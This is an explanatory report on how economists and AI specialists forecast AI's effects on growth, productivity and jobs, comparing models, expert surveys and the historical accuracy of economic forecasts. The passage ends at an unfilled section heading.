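# Eliciting and Combining Expert Forecasts of AI's Economic Effects

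## What does it mean to forecast AI's effect on the economy?

A forecast of AI's economic effect is an estimate of how much artificial intelligence will change a country's output, productivity or employment by some date. Economists, AI researchers, banks and public bodies publish such estimates. Some expect a change too small to notice, while others expect economies to grow several times faster than any rich country does today. Neither data nor economic models can yet resolve this disagreement, because most of the effect, if it comes, is still in the future, and the models depend on inputs that somebody has to guess.

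Risk analysts face a similar problem with volcanoes, dams and epidemics, where officials must often decide before they have enough evidence. They sometimes use expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts state their uncertainty about a quantity numerically. Some analysts also test the experts on questions with known answers and give the better performers more weight in the final forecast. Economists could, in principle, forecast AI's effects the same way.

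### The quantities

The broadest quantity is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Forecasters usually ask how fast it grows after inflation. It can grow because people work more, because firms add machines and buildings, or because the country produces more with the same labour and capital. Economists call that last source total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth not explained by more labour or capital.

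The distinction matters for AI because a new data centre adds to GDP as investment straight away, even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive. In a US Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports of computers and parts offset much of the gain in some quarters. So someone who expects AI to raise GDP may be expecting an investment boom, a productivity gain, or both.

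The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it misses displaced workers who give up looking. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls when they do. Soto and colleagues track it among younger workers for this reason.

All of these series are imperfect measures of AI's effect. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so if AI makes a service cheaper, measured output can be wrong. They may also attribute a TFP gain to capital. And an *effect* is a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody will observe, so the official figure for US growth in 2035 will not separate out the part that AI caused.

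Growth rates are easy to misjudge because growth compounds. An economy of 100 growing at 2% a year, roughly the recent American pace, reaches 122 after ten years. At 4% it reaches 148, and at 10% it reaches 259. The columnist Tim Harford points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) that 7% a year doubles an economy in a decade.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then converting the answer to a yearly growth rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot but takes only 4.7% growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%, and another fifteen years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as today. Moll and Imas expect that most people would give much lower growth rates if asked this way. They offer no experimental evidence,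 but if they are right, the wording of a question could affect an expert's forecast as much as the expert's view of AI does.

### One formula, two answers

The best-known modelling dispute turns on a single short formula. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu set it out in a paper that circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology cuts costs in one part of the economy, then total productivity rises, to a first approximation, by the size of the cut multiplied by that part's share of GDP. Savings of 10% across a fifth of the economy are worth about 2%. Split into pieces that researchers can estimate, the formula reads:

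TFP gain over ten years = (GDP share of tasks exposed to AI) × (share of those tasks where using AI pays) × (average labour-cost saving) × (labour's share of the value added)

The last term is needed because the studies measure labour savings, and labour is only part of a task's cost. Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.66% over the decade, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

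Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use different numbers in the same formula, 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, which gives 6.8% over the decade, or 0.68 points a year. Three of the inputs differ moderately, by factors of about 3, 2.2 and 1.5, and together these differences make the two estimates differ about tenfold.

Each disagreement comes down to which study to believe and how far to stretch it:

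- **Exposure.** The 20% follows a study that asked, task by task, whether a language model could save significant time. The 60% comes from researchers who rated the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP.
- **Profitability.** Both sides lean on a study of computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in 23% of exposed tasks at current costs. Acemoglu keeps that figure. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which lifts the share to about 50% within ten years.
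- **Savings.** Acemoglu averages two experiments, one with professional writing and one with customer service. He leaves out a third, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because the task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel put it back in.

The higher figure for profitability looks easier to defend, since keeping it at 23% assumes that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. There is more reason for caution about the higher figure for savings. Soto and colleagues note that a 10% gain on one task need not bring a proportional gain for the firm, because other parts of the work may hold it back. Both sets of savings also come from experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier, while the formula depends on the savings that later tools will bring.

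A newer paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), widens the spread further. It comes from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic and runs one model of the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, compares its inputs with those of the other two, though the definitions differ a little. In particular, Korinek and colleagues express savings as a fall in the logarithm of cost, so 0.30 means roughly 26% cheaper and 0.80 means roughly 55% cheaper.

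| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share where AI pays or spreads | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
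| Extra TFP growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, it is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios. They show what would follow if half of all tasks were exposed to AI, but not how likely that is.

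Estimates depend on what a model leaves out as well as on its inputs. The four-term formula covers AI doing existing tasks more cheaply but omits AI helping to discover new ideas, which Aghion and Bunel think could raise growth permanently. Korinek and colleagues include discovery and find that it adds little by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back. They say their model probably understates the effect, however, because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Other methods give intermediate estimates. Aghion and Bunel also used historical comparisons to estimate that AI would add about 0.8 points a year to labour productivity growth if it repeats the digital boom of the late 1990s, and 1.3 if it repeats electrification. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, built their estimate up from 65 American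 industries and got as much as 0.9 points a year of extra TFP growth.

### The case for and against double-digit growth

Most of these estimates are additions to productivity growth, and apart from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario they are small. Many people in the AI industry instead talk about total GDP growth, and their figures are far larger. Moll and Imas collect several examples. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. An Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. They call such predictions common among AI insiders and cite Cunningham's (2025) list of growth forecasts.

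Moll and Imas do not doubt the technology. They expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, and they accept that textbook growth theory allows double-digit growth. Ordinarily a country that piles up machines gets less and less from each one, because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines can do the workers' jobs as well, that brake comes off. Their objection is that, for this to happen within ten to fifteen years, five things must all be true:

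1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that machines now make. If they spend their savings on goods that still need a human or a scarce physical input, those goods come to dominate the economy and set its pace.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

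They think several of these will fail and call growth above 10% in that period "extremely unlikely". They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would still be about double the present rate. They have also bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

The argument gets much of its force from requiring all five conditions to hold at once, but the conditions are not independent. An AI able to automate most jobs quickly would probably automate a good deal of research too, so multiplying five separate probabilities would understate the chance that all five hold. The bet is also easier to win than the argument, because a year of 12% growth would refute the prediction but not lose the bet. Moll and Imas add that Anthropic's own model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. That is weak evidence, because the label doesn't show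 how likely the scenario is.

The second condition matters most, and modellers disagree about it. Charles Jones, a growth theorist who co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, compares production to a chain whose weak links limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that computers already invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert, so growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links. By contrast, in simulations in *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, growth can pass 20% a year once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks. The two sides disagree about how much the remaining human tasks hold back everything else. Korinek and colleagues, who needed a number for how easily one task can substitute for another, report that published estimates fall on both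 sides of the value at which bottlenecks stop mattering much.

### What US data show by late 2026

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found a sharp boom in data-centre investment and rapidly growing use of AI, though most firms used it lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs looked small and mixed, with some sign of harm to people early in their careers, and effects on overall productivity also looked small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they judge that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. A few months earlier, in March 2026, Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the figures was showing signs of AI gains. The timing of the pickup supports the Federal Reserve economists' view, as does Soto and colleagues'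 finding that productivity trends in the industries most and least exposed to AI have stayed fairly consistent.

Recent productivity figures do not settle the question. Official figures show that US output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but a single quarter is a noisy guide. Over the full year to that quarter, the rise was 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives, who reported larger gains inside their firms than the measured ones.

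Economic data that show little effect from AI so far are compatible with nearly the whole range of forecasts. Electricity took about thirty years to raise factory productivity, because owners first had to rebuild their plants around it. In Korinek and colleagues' model, almost all of the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios opens after 2027.

### Stating a forecast as probabilities

Few of the numbers above come with a probability. Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, but they got it by multiplying all the lowest inputs together and then all the highest, so readers can't tell from it how likely the true value is to fall inside.

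For example, suppose Maria's friend asks her how long the drive to the airport will take. If she says "about 45 minutes", he still won't know how early to leave. She could instead give a 5% chance of getting there in under 35 minutes, a 50% chance of under 45 and a 95% chance of under 75. Each of those times is a quantile, a value she thinks the truth has a stated chance of falling below. They are her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The span from 35 to 75 minutes is a probability range, which she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true time.

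One slow drive does not show that Maria was wrong, since she allowed for it, but a log of a hundred drives can test her forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If Maria is well calibrated, about five of the hundred drives should take less than 35 minutes, about fifty less than 45, and about five more than 75. If thirty take more than 75 minutes, she is overconfident and her ranges need to be wider. A taxi driver who checks the traffic every morning might give ranges half as wide as Maria's and be just as well calibrated, which would make his forecast more useful.

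Eliciting Maria's judgement means asking her for those three numbers, with a clear explanation of what they mean, instead of settling for "about 45 minutes". Combining judgements means turning her numbers and the taxi driver's into a single forecast. The friend could weight the two equally, or he could check both logs and give more weight to whoever has done better.

To forecast AI's effect on the economy, economists might estimate how fast US total factor productivity (TFP) will grow on average over the next ten years. Each economist would give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These percentiles show whether two economists whose best guesses differ tenfold have ranges that overlap a lot or not at all. Such forecasts are hard to score because each ten-year growth rate gives only one result, long after anyone needed the forecast. Analysts who want to score economists on AI therefore need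 other questions from the same field whose answers are already known or will be soon.

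## What have economists and AI specialists forecast so far?

The most thorough attempt to collect forecasts about AI with percentiles is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, 560 people answered questions about the American economy in 2030 and 2050: 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the economists study growth and technological change, and the rest mainly study AI. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy at American think tanks and similar bodies. Superforecasters are people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, in this case mostly about geopolitics. The survey took about eight hours on average.

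### Three versions of 2030

Karger and colleagues described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person could. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

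A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios covered only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it.

On average, economists gave a 38.6% probability to the slow-progress scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one. Superforecasters gave 45.0% to slow progress and 12.6% to rapid progress, while the public gave 18.1% to rapid progress.

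Respondents then made unconditional forecasts of the economy, which reflected everything they believed, including their doubts about AI, and conditional forecasts, which assumed that a stated scenario had come true. They gave a 50th percentile for every outcome, and also a 10th and a 90th for some. The table shows the median 50th percentile in each group. Growth figures for 2030 are yearly averages over 2025–2029, and those for 2050 are averages over 2045–2049.

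| | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP growth, % a year** (2.4 in 2021–2025) | | | | |
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| **TFP growth, % a year** (1.0 in 2025) | | | | |
| Economists | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
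| AI experts | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Public | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| **Labour-force participation, %** (62.6 in 2025) | | | | |
| Economists | 61.0 | 59.1 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| AI experts | 61.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 62.0 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Public | 62.0 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| **Wealth held by the richest 10%, %** (71.2 in 2023) | | | | |
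| Economists | 73.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| AI experts | 72.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Superforecasters | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Public | 72.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

### Much better AI, slightly faster growth

On average, economists thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not, yet their median forecast was for GDP to grow at almost its present rate. These forecasts are consistent. Economists' median forecasts for growth up to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate and 3.3% in the rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches the unconditional forecast. The rapid scenario adds little more than a tenth of a point because its growth forecast is only about one point above the average of the other two, and economists on average gave it a one-in-seven chance.

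In their written explanations, economists most often attributed their low forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, pointing to how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to spread. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The 20% of all respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles.

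A growth forecast of 2.5% is still high for professional economists. Of the nine official and private forecasts for 2025–2029 that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%. If AI advances rapidly and growth rises gradually to 3.5% by the late 2040s, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than if growth held steady at 2.5%.

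More surprisingly, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario, although by 2050 machines would have been better and no more expensive than people at most work for about twenty years. Even Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will reach double digits soon, have a higher baseline of 4 to 5%. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

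The economists' ranges include larger changes than their median forecasts. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, their median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth were 1.0% and 7.0%, so a typical economist saw about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%. The AI experts' range was 2.3% to 9.3%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, gives the economists' range for labour-force participation in the rapid scenario as 45.5% to 61%.

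Economists expected AI to affect labor force participation much more than unemployment. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast 6% unemployment in 2050, compared with 5% in their unconditional forecast. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's share of the decline in participation by comparing the slow scenario, where the rate falls to 59.2%, with the rapid one, where it falls to 55.0%. The 4.2-point gap is equivalent to about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

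They also asked which occupations would grow by 2030. Economists expected personal care and health work to grow and jobs for clerks and machine operators to decline. Their forecasts were unrelated to a widely used measure of which jobs language models could speed up. Acemoglu's formula takes its exposure term from the same type of measure. The study doesn't show why the forecasts and the measure were unrelated, but economists may doubt the measure or think that exposed jobs can grow as well as shrink.

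Groups with similar forecasts could still want very different policies. Asked about six possible responses to AI, 71.8% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. Among the public, 57.1% supported the guarantee.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham compiled 14 published estimates of AI's effect on growth, dated from March 2023 to September 2025. Twelve of them range from 0.07 to 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. The other two are 18% and 30%, and both come from models in which AI takes over most or all work. Some of the estimates share inputs, so they are not independent. Papers for the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank reuse Acemoglu's formula with changes, and the Bank for International Settlements based its productivity assumption partly on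 a Goldman Sachs estimate that is also on the list. Not all of the estimates are forecasts. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch AI model that produces 30%, wrote that he did not personally expect growth like that in the US over the next ten years.

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion from this spread that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and Epoch AI forecast very different growth mainly because they expect AI to have different capabilities. If so, forecasters could narrow the gap by watching how AI's capabilities develop.

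Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their economists by measuring how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from each source. They used variance, a standard measure of spread equal to the square of the standard deviation. For growth up to 2030 they proceeded as follows:

1. They turned each economist's percentiles into a full distribution. For growth they fitted a bell curve. An economist whose answers matched the published medians would have given 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0% unconditionally, and 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5% in the rapid scenario. The fitted curves would have averages of about 2.5 and 3.3 and standard deviations of about 1.2 and 1.7.
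2. They worked out what each economist must believe about the other two scenarios, which they merged because nobody had given 10th and 90th percentiles for them. The economist's unconditional average must equal the average of the rapid and non-rapid forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the non-rapid average is (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) ÷ 0.86, or about 2.4. A similar calculation gives its standard deviation, about 1.0. For 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, this produced a negative variance, which is impossible, and Karger and colleagues left those economists out.
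3. They pooled the economists into one distribution. The process is like drawing a scenario at random according to its average probability, then drawing an economist, then drawing a growth rate from that economist's curve. Economists who thought the scenario more likely have a better chance of selection. The pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 1.49 points and so a variance of about 2.23.
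4. They split that variance using the law of total variance, which states that the total equals the average variance inside groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. They applied it to scenarios and then to economists, which gives four parts.

| Share of the variance in GDP growth forecasts for 2030 | What it comes from |
|---|---|
| 78.7% | Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario |
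| 16.1% | Differences between economists' average forecasts for the same scenario |
| 4.9% | Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen |
| 0.3% | Differences between economists in the probabilities they give the scenarios |

Every percentage is a share of the same 2.23. The first two rows add up to 94.9%, but most of that is individual economists' own uncertainty about growth, which would remain even if they all agreed with each other. Only two rows measure disagreement. Differences over what AI would do to the economy account for 16.1%, about fifty times the 0.3% from differences over how fast AI will improve. For labour-force participation in 2050, the corresponding figures are 39.7% and 0.2%.

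The result holds up reasonably well for the economists in the survey, but there are several reasons to be careful in using it against Cunningham. Most importantly, scenarios can explain only a little of the spread when they lead to similar growth. For the typical economist in step 2, rapid progress adds about 0.9 points. The variance between two scenarios is the product of their probabilities times the square of that gap, here 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.9², or about 0.1 out of 2.23. Somebody who expected 18% growth from full automation would have a gap more than fifteen times as large, and a one-in-seven chance of rapid progress would account for most of the variance. Cunningham was explaining a list that includes such models, while few people in the survey seem to have held such views. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even their rapid scenario may fall short of what the boldest people in the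 industry expect.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. Economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was, with a quarter giving it less than 17% and another quarter more than 60%. Disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate is counted in the 16.1% as disagreement about economics. This probably accounts for only one or two of those sixteen points, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are just 0.6 percentage points apart.

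The scenarios were also broad enough that two people's growth forecasts could differ because they imagined different AI, such as very capable software with clumsy robots or the reverse. Karger and colleagues found little sign of such differences in the written explanations. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

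Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the distributions, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. The cap does not affect the medians in the table above. It matters little for economists, whose pooled 90th percentile for 2050 was 8.4% in the rapid scenario. But the AI experts' pooled 90th percentile reached the cap for both 2030 and 2050, and some forecast growth well above it. The cap therefore obscures their forecasts of growth above 10%, the range that Moll and Imas and the AI industry are arguing about.

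### Who answered, and what they earned

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts. Only 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 121 remained after the researchers removed people who did not meet their criteria. The team also invited 54 superforecasters it already knew, and 38 (70%) took part.

Such a low response rate would matter if the people who agreed to spend a working day on AI forecasts thought differently about AI from those who declined. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the separate list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The researchers therefore gave more weight to answers from economists whose continent or level of experience was underrepresented. This lowered the GDP forecasts slightly and changed the participation forecasts more, though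 within the range of uncertainty. Weighting cannot correct for traits the researchers did not observe, such as enthusiasm for AI, and the AI experts' answers were not weighted.

The weights also did not account for forecasting skill. An economist's answers counted for more when few others with the same experience and from the same region had replied, regardless of that economist's forecasting record. Nobody answered test questions with known answers. The superforecasters had a proven record, but mostly on questions about world politics that resolved much sooner than 2030.

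Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and superforecasters $60. The organisers also offered prizes for the best written explanations, including ten of $500 for the experts. No payment depended on accuracy, which is understandable because the outcomes won't be known until 2030 and 2050. The prizes probably produced more careful explanations, but a respondent could win one with a well-argued forecast that turned out badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to find out over time which groups were most accurate.

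The width of the forecast ranges also depends on how the answers are combined. The table above takes the median of each percentile, while the variance analysis pools whole distributions, which produces wider ranges.

### Other polls of economists

Most other polls ask broader questions. The University of Chicago's Clark Center asks leading economists how far they agree with a statement. According to Karger and colleagues, its panel mostly agreed that AI would raise productivity but was uncertain by how much. Robeco's *Divergent*, an investor newsletter, reports a Clark Center poll from February 2026 in which nearly 60% of economists thought AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Economists usually expect faster growth to raise this rate, so most of them probably expected no great acceleration, although AI's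 effects on the rate could also cancel one another out.

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* published a poll of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. According to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI over the next ten years. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment. The poll shows the direction of opinion, but nobody will be able to check the forecast in 2036, because "significantly" could mean 0.2 points a year to one economist and 2 points to another. The 54% is also a share of economists rather than a probability that the gains will happen.

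The *Financial Times* and Chicago's Booth business school also run a regular survey of macroeconomists with much more precise questions. In the June 2026 round (Kent Clark Center, *Survey 21*, 2026), 47 economists estimated inflation over the year to December and gave probabilities for the date of the next recession. The survey also collects 10th and 90th percentiles for GDP growth. Most of its questions cover the next year or two, so it is better suited to tracking the investment boom than to tracking long-run productivity. In the latest round, described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), respondents expected growth to continue and most often put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI-related spending.

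### What has changed since February 2026

AI's software skills have improved quickly since the survey closed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures AI's abilities by how long its tasks take a human expert. In early March 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her mid-January software forecasts for the year already felt "much too conservative". As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is close to the software part of the slow scenario for 2030, though the scenario also covers robots and requires AI to match people on cost and reliability.

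Expectations about AI progress seem to have changed faster than forecasts for the economy. In February 2026 a related survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, found higher probabilities for the rapid scenario than Karger and colleagues had, but nearly the same economic forecasts. We would expect this from the arithmetic above. If economists doubled their probability of rapid progress from 14% to 28% and changed nothing else, their forecast for growth up to 2030 would rise by only about 0.14 points.

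None of the polls from later in 2026 repeated the survey's questions, so they don't show exactly how far economists' views have moved. The polls that touch on AI suggest that many economists still see adoption as the main limit. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that in November economists told Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, that firms, rather than the technology, set the pace of adoption and that AI use is "wide but shallow". In the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026), published in September, AI was the leading source of optimism among chief economists, but they were uncertain about the outlook for AI investment.

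## How accurate have economists' forecasts been?

Economists have published forecasts of growth, recessions and productivity for more than half a century, and we can compare those with what happened, though we can't yet check their forecasts for 2030. Their growth forecasts have typically missed by about a percentage point. Economists have rarely predicted recessions or booms a year ahead, and they were slow to notice big changes in the trend of American productivity. When they gave probabilities for growth more than a year ahead, their ranges were too narrow.

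### Growth over the next few years

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the economic forecasts behind the US federal budget, regularly reviews their accuracy. In *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record*, CBO (2023) compared its forecasts with the White House's and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. It measured each error as the forecast growth rate minus the actual one. In January 2017, for example, it forecast average growth of 2.2% over 2017 and 2018. Growth averaged 2.6%, so the error was −0.4 percentage points.

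| Errors in forecasts of real growth, points a year | CBO | White House | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-year forecasts, 1980–2021** | | | |
| Average error | about 0 | 0.3 | about 0 |
| Average size of error | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Root mean square error | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| **Five-year forecasts, 1979–2018** | | | |
| Average error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average size of error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
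| Root mean square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The average error shows whether forecasts were too high or too low overall, because misses in opposite directions cancel out. The average absolute error is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more.

An error of one percentage point is large for an economy that usually grows by two or three percent a year. The five-year errors are slightly smaller, probably because a recession and the recovery after it partly cancel out. But they still add up, so an economy that grows one point a year faster than forecast for five years ends up about 5% larger than expected.

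CBO also found that the three sets of forecasts tended to go wrong together. CBO is legally required to assume that current laws will stay in place, so in early 2009 its forecast left out a stimulus that Congress passed weeks later. But this requirement doesn't seem to be the main reason for CBO's errors, because the Blue Chip forecasters have no such requirement and missed by about as much.

The table compares experts only with other experts. Judging their skill also calls for a naive benchmark, such as a rule that growth will always equal its long-run average. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) provides a partial comparison. In January of the year before a recession, the average private forecast was very close to the average for all years, so forecasters did little better than the naive rule would have. From about the middle of that year, their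 forecasts began to fall below the usual level, while the rule's forecast would have stayed the same.

*Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024) compares the US survey's forecasts with those of language models. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run the survey since 1990, with a panel of about forty. Hansen, Horton and colleagues gave language models the backgrounds of real panellists, the economic data available at the time and the median forecast from the previous survey. The simulated panel forecast GDP and unemployment more accurately than the human panel in 63–81% of the surveys from 1990 to 2023.

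That result probably overstates the models' skill, because they had learned about most of those years in training, and telling them to use only data available at the time cannot fully remove that knowledge. The models also relied on the human forecasts they were compared with, and their average error for GDP rose by 53% to 757% when they weren't given the previous human median.

### Recessions and booms

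The best-known evidence on recessions comes from Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who first studied the question in 2001. He pooled many countries because one country's recent history has too few recessions for reliable statistics (San Francisco Fed, *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*). In a 2018 study, An and colleagues examined 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, counting a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year. They found 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years (12%), then checked when the average private forecast first predicted a fall in output.

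| Date of the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

The IMF's forecasts did about as well, predicting 6 of the 153 in the first April. Its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the private forecasters. The economist Andrew Brigden found a worse record in a count of IMF forecasts that includes many small countries. Forecasts made in the spring of the downturn year itself showed only 111 slumps, less than a quarter of the true number (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

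Of the 153 recessions in the sample, 40 were part of the global slump of 2009, so the sample contains fewer separate events than it seems to. In April of the year before each recession, forecasters had predicted none of the 70 recessions before 2008 and 5 of the 83 from 2008 on, a slight improvement that may be due to practice or luck.

American forecasters raise few false alarms about recessions, but they usually predict real ones late. According to Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, eight of the US survey panel's recession forecasts matched real recessions and two, in 1988 and 2022, were wrong. Most of the eight came after the downturn had started.

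These counts make forecasters look worse than they are. A central forecast describes the middle of the possible outcomes, so an economist who knows that a country has a 12% chance of recession should still forecast growth, and will be wrong every time a recession comes. The 5 out of 153 therefore shows only that, 20 months before the end of the year in question, forecasters rarely thought a recession more likely than not. Forecasters would deserve criticism if they ignored the 12% chance, but a central forecast can't show whether they did.

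Forecasters miss booms too, which is more relevant to AI. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average, and found 175 of them. Forecasts for those years also started near the usual growth rate. In December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low, whereas forecasts for recession years were nearly right by October. Later revisions to the data may explain part of that gap.

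### Productivity and longer-run growth

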